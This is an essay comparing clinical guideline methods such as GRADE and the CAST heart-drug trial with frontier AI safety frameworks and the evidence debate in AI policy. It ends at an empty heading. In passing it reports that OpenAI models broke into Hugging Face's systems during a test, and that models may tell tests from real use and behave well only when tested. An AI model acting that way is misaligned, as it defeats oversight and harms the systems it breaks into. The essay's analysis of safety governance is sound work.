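# Borrowing clinical guideline methodology to write frontier AI safety frameworks

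## How medical guidelines and AI safety frameworks are made

A clinical practice guideline is a document of recommendations for patient care, such as which tests and treatments suit which patients. Medical societies, national health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) write these guidelines for clinicians. A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Both kinds of document guide decisions where the evidence is incomplete and a mistake could lead to deaths. Medicine has explicit methods for getting from evidence to a recommendation, developed over more than thirty years. The first framework from an AI company appeared in 2023, and the companies have no shared method for writing one.

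### From question to recommendation in medicine

Before these methods existed, advice to clinicians came mostly from informal consensus. A professional society gathered respected specialists, who discussed a condition and wrote down what they agreed on. They did not have to search the literature systematically or say which studies supported each recommendation, so readers could not tell whether a recommendation was based on large trials or on habit. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) dates the modern period from a 1992 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health. The report defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements" that help practitioners and patients decide about care in specific circumstances.

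When choosing a topic, guideline bodies tend to favor conditions that are common or costly, that kill or disable many people, and for which practice varies even though care is known to make a difference. They then narrow the topic to a question with four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) uses WHO's guideline on drugs for COVID-19 as one example. In its question about baricitinib, a drug that dampens inflammation, the population is patients with severe or critical COVID-19, the intervention is baricitinib, the comparison is standard care without it, and the outcomes include death and the need for mechanical ventilation. Outcomes should matter to patients in their own right. Trialists like surrogate outcomes such as blood oxygen because they can measure them quickly and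 in few patients, but a treatment may raise blood oxygen without preventing deaths.

The next step is a systematic review. Reviewers fix their method in advance, search for every study on the question, judge the quality of each and, where they can, combine the results. For baricitinib, the evidence on deaths came from four randomised trials with 10,815 patients. The drug lowered the odds of death by 17 percent, which works out at about 110 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 130, or 20 fewer (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 30 fewer).

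Guideline developers then rate how certain they are of such an estimate, usually with GRADE, a system that more than 110 guideline organisations have endorsed. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Each rating applies to one outcome across all the studies that measured it, so a single guideline question can have several ratings. For example, WHO had high certainty about baricitinib's effect on deaths but only moderate certainty about its effect on mechanical ventilation, because that estimate was too imprecise.

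The evidence goes to a panel. Eccles and colleagues describe guideline-making as a technical process of reviewing the evidence and a social process of interpreting the review and agreeing on advice; bias in either can spoil the result. Panels usually include several clinical specialties and experts in methodology, and many include patients. Small groups work best with about eight to ten members, though larger groups have worked. Members declare their financial and professional interests. They weigh benefits against harms and burdens, and consider how much patients' preferences vary.

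Guideline panels produce recommendations, each with a direction (for or against) and a strength. A strong recommendation means that almost all well-informed patients would choose the option. A conditional one, which some organisations call weak, means that most would but a minority would not, so clinician and patient need to discuss it. WHO's COVID-19 guideline, for example, strongly recommends corticosteroids for severe or critical disease. Panels should generally not make strong recommendations based on low certainty evidence, although GRADE allows a few exceptions.

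Outsiders read the draft before publication. Some guideline groups also hold an open forum, where patients, insurers, manufacturers and professional associations can criticise the proposals or bring evidence that the panel missed. The panel then deliberates in private and keeps control of the text. Guidelines also need updating after publication, because new trials can overturn old advice. Doctors once promoted activated protein C for septic shock, until further research found that it increased bleeding and did not reduce deaths. Updates can also come too slowly. In 2021 the European Society of Cardiology did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, for one common form of heart failure. Trials published shortly after its deadline for new evidence showed with high certainty that the drugs reduce hospital admissions for these patients, but the society had still not changed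 its advice by February 2023.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine set out what it expected of all this in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, a report with eight standards:

1. **Transparency.** Developers publish how they made the guideline and who paid for it.
2. **Conflicts of interest.** Candidates for the panel declare their interests before selection. Members with conflicts stay in the minority, the chairs should have none, and funders take no part in development.
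3. **Panel composition.** The group includes experts in method, clinicians and people whom the guideline will affect, patients among them.
4. **Systematic reviews.** The panel works from reviews that meet the Institute's separate standards for systematic reviews.
5. **Evidence and strength.** For each recommendation the panel explains its reasoning, describes benefits and harms, and rates both its confidence in the evidence and the strength of the advice.
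6. **Wording.** The panel uses a standard form of words, so that readers know exactly what to do and in which circumstances.
7. **External review.** Reviewers from all the relevant groups comment in confidence, the panel records how it dealt with their comments, and the public gets to see a draft.
8. **Updating.** Developers record the dates of the review and of publication, follow the new literature, and revise the guideline when new evidence would change it.

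Many guidelines fall short of this. Scores on checklists such as AGREE II have improved over the years, but Lima and colleagues report that guidelines still often lack a systematic review, handle conflicts of interest poorly and neglect what patients value. Some panels use the terms of a method without doing the work it requires. A European society's guideline on bedside ultrasound for critically ill newborns and children cited GRADE and three other methods, and its panel reported moderate quality evidence for 28 of 39 recommendations. The guideline referenced seven randomised trials, all on using ultrasound to place catheters, and did not present the evidence for other uses. A company could make the same mistake if it borrowed these terms for its safety framework without following the methods.

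### What a safety framework contains

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to write frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares their frameworks. METR found nine common elements, and six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine. All twelve frameworks covered safeguards on released models, accountability and updates to the framework. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of a model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight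 gave conditions for halting development. Seven covered how to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

AI safety frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards. Companies derive these thresholds from threat models, which describe plausible ways a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, for example, identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. It calls the resulting thresholds Critical Capability Levels and groups them into misuse, machine learning research and misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common concerns across companies.

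OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that has them. "Critical" capabilities open an unprecedented kind of threat and require safeguards even during development. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. This threshold has the four parts of a clinical question, although OpenAI does not present it that way: a population (people with basic technical training), an intervention (the model), a comparison (the tools of 2021) and an outcome (a known biological or chemical threat). Many thresholds in other frameworks are looser. Microsoft, for example, deliberately keeps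 its thresholds qualitative because it considers the assessment of frontier AI risk to be at an early stage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons: one for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and one for replacing scarce world-class experts in designing new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough autonomy and access to sabotage important work. The fourth, on automated research, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

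Anthropic sets safeguards for each threshold. For the first, these include classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences, and controls against theft of the model weights. For automated research, it adds central logging of all critical AI development work, and AI systems analyse the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

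Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes both testing and judgement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), staff first set the score that would be worrying, then run automated evaluations that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. A low score can help rule the ability out. If the score is high, the company looks at further evidence, such as experts' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour and costly third-party tests, because the score alone does not prove that the model has the ability. Finally, it makes a "holistic judgment" based on everything available. OpenAI has at times treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, when staff could not rule it out.

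The people who write and approve these policies work for the companies or sit on their boards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of its directors. The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, reviews the evidence on each model, and advises the company's leaders. The leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

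OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a safety framework works in practice. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran it with access to tools. After gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which brought stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

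### Frameworks, standards and laws at the end of 2026

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by consensus for many organisations to use. For example, any firm may adopt ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and an independent auditor can certify that the firm conforms. A safety framework in its original form binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. A law binds companies whether they agree or not, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. These categories have begun to overlap because legislators modelled laws on the companies' practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union.

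Anthropic released version 3.4 of its policy on 8 July 2026. The policy's public history lists nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the first version, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the recommendations on its own, since the total risk also depends on its competitors. It still promises to delay its work as needed in certain circumstances, such as when it clearly leads the field with a model past the threshold for automated research.

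Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must use them to describe its threat models, evidence and safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must get an outside review of a report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

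OpenAI has two frameworks. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was released in April 2025, but most of its content dates from December 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Frontier Governance Framework, released in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. At its release, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

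OpenAI is now revising that foundation. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework and intended to involve outside organisations. It had already paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Who inside the company would do the rewriting is disputed. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team* that press reports said OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company insists that the team remains.

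In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents a safety case as the ideal, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. At the time, the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In mid-November it was still rating new models by the High and Critical levels, and EconoTimes lists GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity.

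Google DeepMind's framework stood at version 3.0 in METR's comparison of December 2025. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework and keeps it up to date. The framework must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the signatory's model has not yet reached. Signatories also submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents.

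California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, made publishing a framework a legal duty for companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, as well as its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors, its internal governance and its response to incidents. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must follow its framework, review it every year and give reasons for any material change. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

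New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

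These rules have changed who can hold a company to its framework, and they specify many of the topics the framework must address. They leave much of the reasoning to the company. A developer in California must describe its approach to thresholds but can choose that approach. The European Code is more demanding because it requires signatories to have measurable tiers, though they can meet that requirement without a systematic review or a certainty rating of the kind used in medical guidelines.

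### The steps side by side

Some features of the frameworks resemble guideline methods only superficially. OpenAI's High and Critical levels rank how dangerous a model's abilities are, whereas GRADE's levels rank how sure one can be of an estimate. Two models can both be rated Critical, one on strong evidence and the other only because staff could not rule the ability out. Anthropic's two columns, firm plans for itself and recommendations for the industry, might remind a doctor of strong and conditional recommendations, but they differ in whether Anthropic can act alone, not in the strength of the evidence.

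The pairing below is illustrative and does not come from a published source. It draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, and "none" means that neither company describes an equivalent step.

| Guideline step | Nearest counterpart in a safety framework | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Question in four parts | Threat model and capability threshold | Partial: some thresholds specify an actor, a comparison and an outcome |
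| Systematic review | Tests of the company's own models, plus literature reviews and expert advice | None: no search for all studies by a method fixed in advance |
| Rating of certainty | Overall judgement by company experts | None: no scale for confidence in the evidence |
| Panel discussion | Internal experts and advisers, then executives and sometimes the board | Partial: the company's own people decide |
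| Graded recommendation | Safeguards tied to each threshold | None: the levels rank danger |
| External review | Outside review of some of Anthropic's Risk Reports; expert feedback at OpenAI | Partial: Anthropic's reviewers assess the reports, not the policy |
| Update | Numbered versions, with a public change log at Anthropic | Close, though without a fresh search of the literature |

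## The case for adopting medical guideline methods

One argument for using medical guideline methods in AI is that AI policy has few agreed ways of judging evidence, whereas health policy has GRADE. Another is that before such methods were routine in medicine, confident experts promoted treatments that killed patients.

### Deciding what counts as evidence

Twenty AI researchers and policy scholars made the first argument in the journal *Science* in July 2025. They say that a field needs certification (deciding whether a piece of evidence is credible) and synthesis (reviewing many pieces that may conflict) before its research can guide policy. Health policy has GRADE for certification, and other mature fields can at least rely on peer review. According to the paper, both certification and synthesis are at an early stage in AI.

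The main attempt so far is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They used their own judgement of each source's originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, rather than relying on peer review alone. These criteria help to select sources but, unlike GRADE, do not rate each conclusion.

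The report found that some AI risks already cause harm, including scams, sexual images made without consent, and unreliable output. It found only partial evidence for others, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which are the main concerns of safety frameworks. The evidence on hacking has since become much stronger, most obviously when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

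The *Science* paper argues that policy should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. But according to the paper, nobody knows how far experts agree on which kinds of evidence could show that a model adds to the risk of biological weapons. If experts have not settled that, a new experiment may not change anyone's mind.

Organisations define even basic terms such as "uplift" differently. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND counts any improvement in human performance as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word to mean help for bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means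 a change in performance from one model version to the next. Policymakers cannot combine results that measure such different things.

The *Science* paper also argues that policy should produce evidence as well as use it. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release and that developers and testers publish the conditions of each test, such as how much time and access the testers had, whether the developer paid them, and whether they were free to disclose bad results. It calls for monitoring of harms after release, and for legal protection for outside researchers who get around a model's safeguards in good faith, which companies' terms of service often forbid. It also favours "if-then" protocols, which fix in advance how policy will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still agree on such a plan. Capability thresholds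 already have this form, and guideline methods could add rules for deciding whether the condition has been met.

In a separate paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the article's lead author, Bommasani (2025), proposes that AI's leading research conference work to form that consensus. He suggests it learn from the UN's climate panel, which publishes dissent alongside its conclusions.

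Researchers have started to fill some of these gaps. According to the *Science* paper, there was no known systematic attempt to apply other fields' consensus methods to AI. In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) adapted GRADE for a review of 2,289 studies on how AI systems divide work among models and their parts. All its ratings for claims that one approach outperforms another were low or very low, partly because researchers had chosen their own baselines for comparison. The review covers performance rather than danger, but it shows that a team can apply GRADE ratings to AI research.

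### The heart drugs that raised deaths

The second argument comes from medical history, and the best-known case concerns drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that disrupt the regular rhythm. By the 1980s, researchers had shown that survivors with many extra beats were unusually likely to die suddenly. Drugs called anti-arrhythmics could suppress these beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs should also prevent sudden deaths. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health, describes this reasoning. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. The benefit seemed so obvious that many thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo in a trial.

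The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and tested three of the drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Patients first tried the drugs to see whether any suppressed their extra beats, as doctors wanted. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had worked for 1,727 of them. Only these 1,727 entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

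The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7 percent) | 22 (3.0 percent) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5 percent) | 9 (1.2 percent) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |

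The drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. An independent monitoring board saw the figures on 11 April 1989, and the organisers stopped this part of the trial that month. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) lists 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine, which soon gave similarly bad results.

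More than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the CAST results became public, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Nobody knows how many people anti-arrhythmic drugs killed, but Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States at the peak. If all 200,000 people had faced the extra risk found in CAST, there would have been roughly 10,000 extra deaths in ten months. Many took the drugs for other rhythm problems, so the estimate of tens of thousands would have to include other anti-arrhythmics or much wider use.

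Some warning signs were available years earlier. *Testing Treatments* reports that a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. In 1980, the cardiologist John Hampton had helped run a trial of lorcainide, a drug in the same class as encainide and flecainide. It suppressed serious arrhythmias, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of 47 on placebo. Hampton (2015) recalls in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* that his team put the difference down to chance, partly because they had not chosen deaths as an outcome in advance and, under the rules of trials, were not supposed to read much into such findings. Several journals rejected the paper, and the results did not appear until 1993. In 1988, reviewers who combined 14 trials of lidocaine, an older anti-arrhythmic, found that it raised the odds of early death by about a third,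 although the result was not statistically significant. Hampton believes that combining the earlier trials as they came in could have helped avoid tens of thousands of deaths.

### What follows from CAST

CAST shows that a treatment can have a plausible mechanism and succeed on a surrogate outcome and still kill people. But blood pressure and cholesterol are also surrogates, and Lauer points out that many drugs that lower them do prevent heart attacks and strokes, so someone has to check each surrogate against the outcome that matters.

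The case is a less clear example of expert consensus. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) adopts the philosopher Bennett Holman's account, in which the experts were divided all along. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. In one survey of American cardiologists, only about half of the 252 who replied gave anti-arrhythmics to patients like those in CAST. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* reports that 98 percent of its 65 respondents had seen the drugs make patients' arrhythmia worse.

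According to Holman, drug companies helped make this divided field look united. The companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a conference to decide whether trials for approval had to measure deaths or only extra beats. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had support from several drug companies, and he used his position to prevent critical discussion. The panel decided that measuring extra beats was enough. The FDA accepted this, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients.

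If Holman is right, having a panel is not enough, because medicine had one here and it reached the wrong answer. The case for guideline methods would then depend at least as much on their rules about conflicts of interest and dissent as on how they rate evidence.

Guideline writers also misused CAST itself. The investigators wrote that they did not know whether their results applied to other kinds of patients. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines nevertheless extended the warning, without relevant data, to a related drug, propafenone, and to other forms of heart disease.

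The closest parallel in AI is the use of test scores as proxies for dangerous abilities. A model might score well on virology questions but give a novice little practical help, or score badly and still help with the one step where the novice was stuck. CAST is a reason to check for these mismatches, but it isn't evidence that they occur in AI tests. It is unclear which AI decision corresponds to prescribing the drug. The lesson is to be wary of reassuring test scores if that decision is releasing a model, or to find out whether a safeguard works and what harm it does if the decision is imposing one.

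### What would change in a safety framework

Nobody appears to have proposed using the whole guideline process, from framing questions to outside appraisal, for AI safety frameworks. The GRADE working group's *What is GRADE?* expresses a hope for evidence-based decisions "across all sectors", but the group developed its system for health care. The *Science* paper mentions GRADE as an example of a mature system but does not call for AI companies to adopt it.

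Several authors have proposed parts of the process or something similar. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) would assess frameworks partly on the evidence behind their threat models, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, since poorly supported commitments may be ineffective or even counterproductive. *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a grid that would rate the certainty of the evidence for each intervention on GRADE's four levels, and gives an example with made-up ratings. One reader replied that such a map requires agreement on what the interventions should achieve, and was unsure what that would be in AI safety.

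*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician, borrows from drug trials rather than guidelines. It calls for independent safety boards and much larger tests. If 3,000 teams try to get dangerous help from a model and all fail, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one such team in 1,000 would succeed. At $1 million per team, that test would cost $3 billion. The essay also notes that the comparison is limited, because drug trials look for harm to the people who take a drug and were never designed to find out whether someone could use it as a weapon.

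The table lists the changes a supporter of guideline methods would expect. Most of the medical rules come from the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards. "Inferred" marks a change that follows from medical practice but that no source discussed here proposes for safety frameworks.

| Change to the framework | Rule in medicine | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stated question behind each rule | Panels start from a question in four parts | Inferred |
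| A cited summary of the evidence | Each recommendation comes with a summary of the evidence and its gaps | Proposed in part: *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* asks for supporting evidence |
| A rating of certainty | The panel rates its confidence in the evidence | Inferred; *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety* proposes ratings for interventions in general |
| A separate rating of strength | The panel rates how firm its advice is | Inferred |
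| Named authors with declared interests | Candidates declare their interests in writing before selection | Inferred; the *Science* authors ask for disclosure about outside testers |
| Recorded dissent | The panel explains any differences of opinion | Inferred; Bommasani discusses it for scientific consensus on AI policy |
| Written replies to reviewers | The panel records why it did or did not act on each comment | Inferred |

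OpenAI's High threshold for biology can illustrate what these changes would do, although nobody appears to have published a version rewritten this way. A guideline panel would see two questions in it. The first, which is more like a diagnostic question, is whether the model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. The second, about treatment, is how much safeguards such as classifiers reduce the number of novices who succeed, compared with releasing the model without them, and how much legitimate research they block. Most of OpenAI's threshold concerns the first question, but a recommendation to use a safeguard also needs an answer to the second.

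The evidence summary would then list the studies on each question, including any that the company had not published. Hampton's lorcainide trial shows why that matters, since reviewers cannot include results they have never seen. OpenAI might rate its certainty about the model's abilities as low and still make the safeguards a firm requirement because a mistake could kill many people. With separate ratings, readers could see that the rule rested on caution and argue with that choice.

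The framework would also name the people who agreed on the rule and list their interests, such as company shares. The *Science* article does this on a small scale by disclosing that one author works part-time for Meta and another advises Nvidia. If two members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group thought the threshold was too high, the published framework would give their reasons. Doctors who prescribed encainide might have been more careful if they had known that some FDA staff doubted the evidence for it.

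## The case against waiting for strong evidence

The heart drug trial shows the danger of acting on weak evidence. Some AI researchers worry more that if governments demand strong evidence before they regulate, they may do nothing about a danger until it has caused a disaster. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can also make the evidence harder to get.

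### Why the existing evidence is a poor guide

Casper and colleagues were responding to a series of calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The same year, seventeen researchers who all later co-wrote the *Science* paper argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

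Casper and colleagues accept the use of evidence, but their first point is that the available studies are a biased sample of the dangers, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements and train a model not to make them, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe different groups.

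There are no past cases of a new kind of disaster to learn from. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. The people who produce the evidence also have their own interests and habits. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. An earlier analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers found that the emphasis was mostly on performance, and rarely on user rights or ethical principles.

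A government that acts only on existing evidence will tend to neglect harms that are undisclosed, hard to measure or unprecedented. A lack of studies on these harms is little evidence of whether they are likely or large.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

The second step in the argument is that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, describes two cases.

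In the early 1950s, several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and supported research organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule came two years later and required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The companies settled with the states in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

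Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. An engineer later warned the institute's internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of climate change.

These cases are a stronger argument for a duty to disclose than for acting on thin evidence. Strong evidence on smoking existed by the 1950s, and the tobacco companies disputed it in public while confirming it in private. Nobody has shown that AI companies are hiding comparable findings, and Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of three quotations concerns AI and which come from the tobacco and climate debates.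 The quotations sound alike, but a request for more evidence can be a delaying tactic in one debate and reasonable in another.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban. It is also a reason to introduce labels, because labels tell people more. They propose 15 goals, all for process rules:

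| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute to study risks and test systems |
| Documentation | Registration of frontier models; basic facts about each model; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing resources; shutdown procedures |
| Accountability | Access to the documents for authorities and, with redactions, the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
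| Risk-mitigation practices | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; reports of serious incidents |

By February 2025, the European Union had met nine of these goals in full and five in part, by the paper's count. Britain and Canada had met only the goal of creating an institute. Laws passed since then in California, New York and Illinois cover several more goals, including incident reports and, in Illinois, independent audits.

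The documentation duties are meant to correct companies' incentive to avoid putting dangers in writing. Lawyers advise caution because an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help someone sue. If every developer has to write a risk assessment, avoiding the subject is no longer the legally safer choice.

One objection is that all this would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost much less than bans, and that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. Others may fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only by persuading policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

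But they give no estimate of the costs and little evidence that such duties reduce harm. Some of the goals also go beyond paperwork, since letting courts compare developers' documents could change who wins a lawsuit. A guideline panel would ask for evidence on these rules as it would for any other intervention.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments would face a hard choice even if no company were stalling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, while researchers need time to study their effects and major laws usually take years. A government that acts early may adopt useless or harmful measures, and these may become entrenched. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave society unprotected.

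More testing will not quickly remove the dilemma, because tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, so they may behave well only during tests.

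Companies have sometimes acted before they had strong evidence. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. For hacking, though, much of the evidence came from the break-in at Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and the dilemma alone doesn't settle whether to act early or wait. That depends on the harm from acting too early compared with the harm from waiting too long. For climate change, the British government's Stern Review estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 percent of GDP a year, compared with about 1 percent for reducing emissions. Casper and colleagues have no such figures for AI, so their case for early action is strongest where the action costs little.

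### Who gains when no evidence counts as safety

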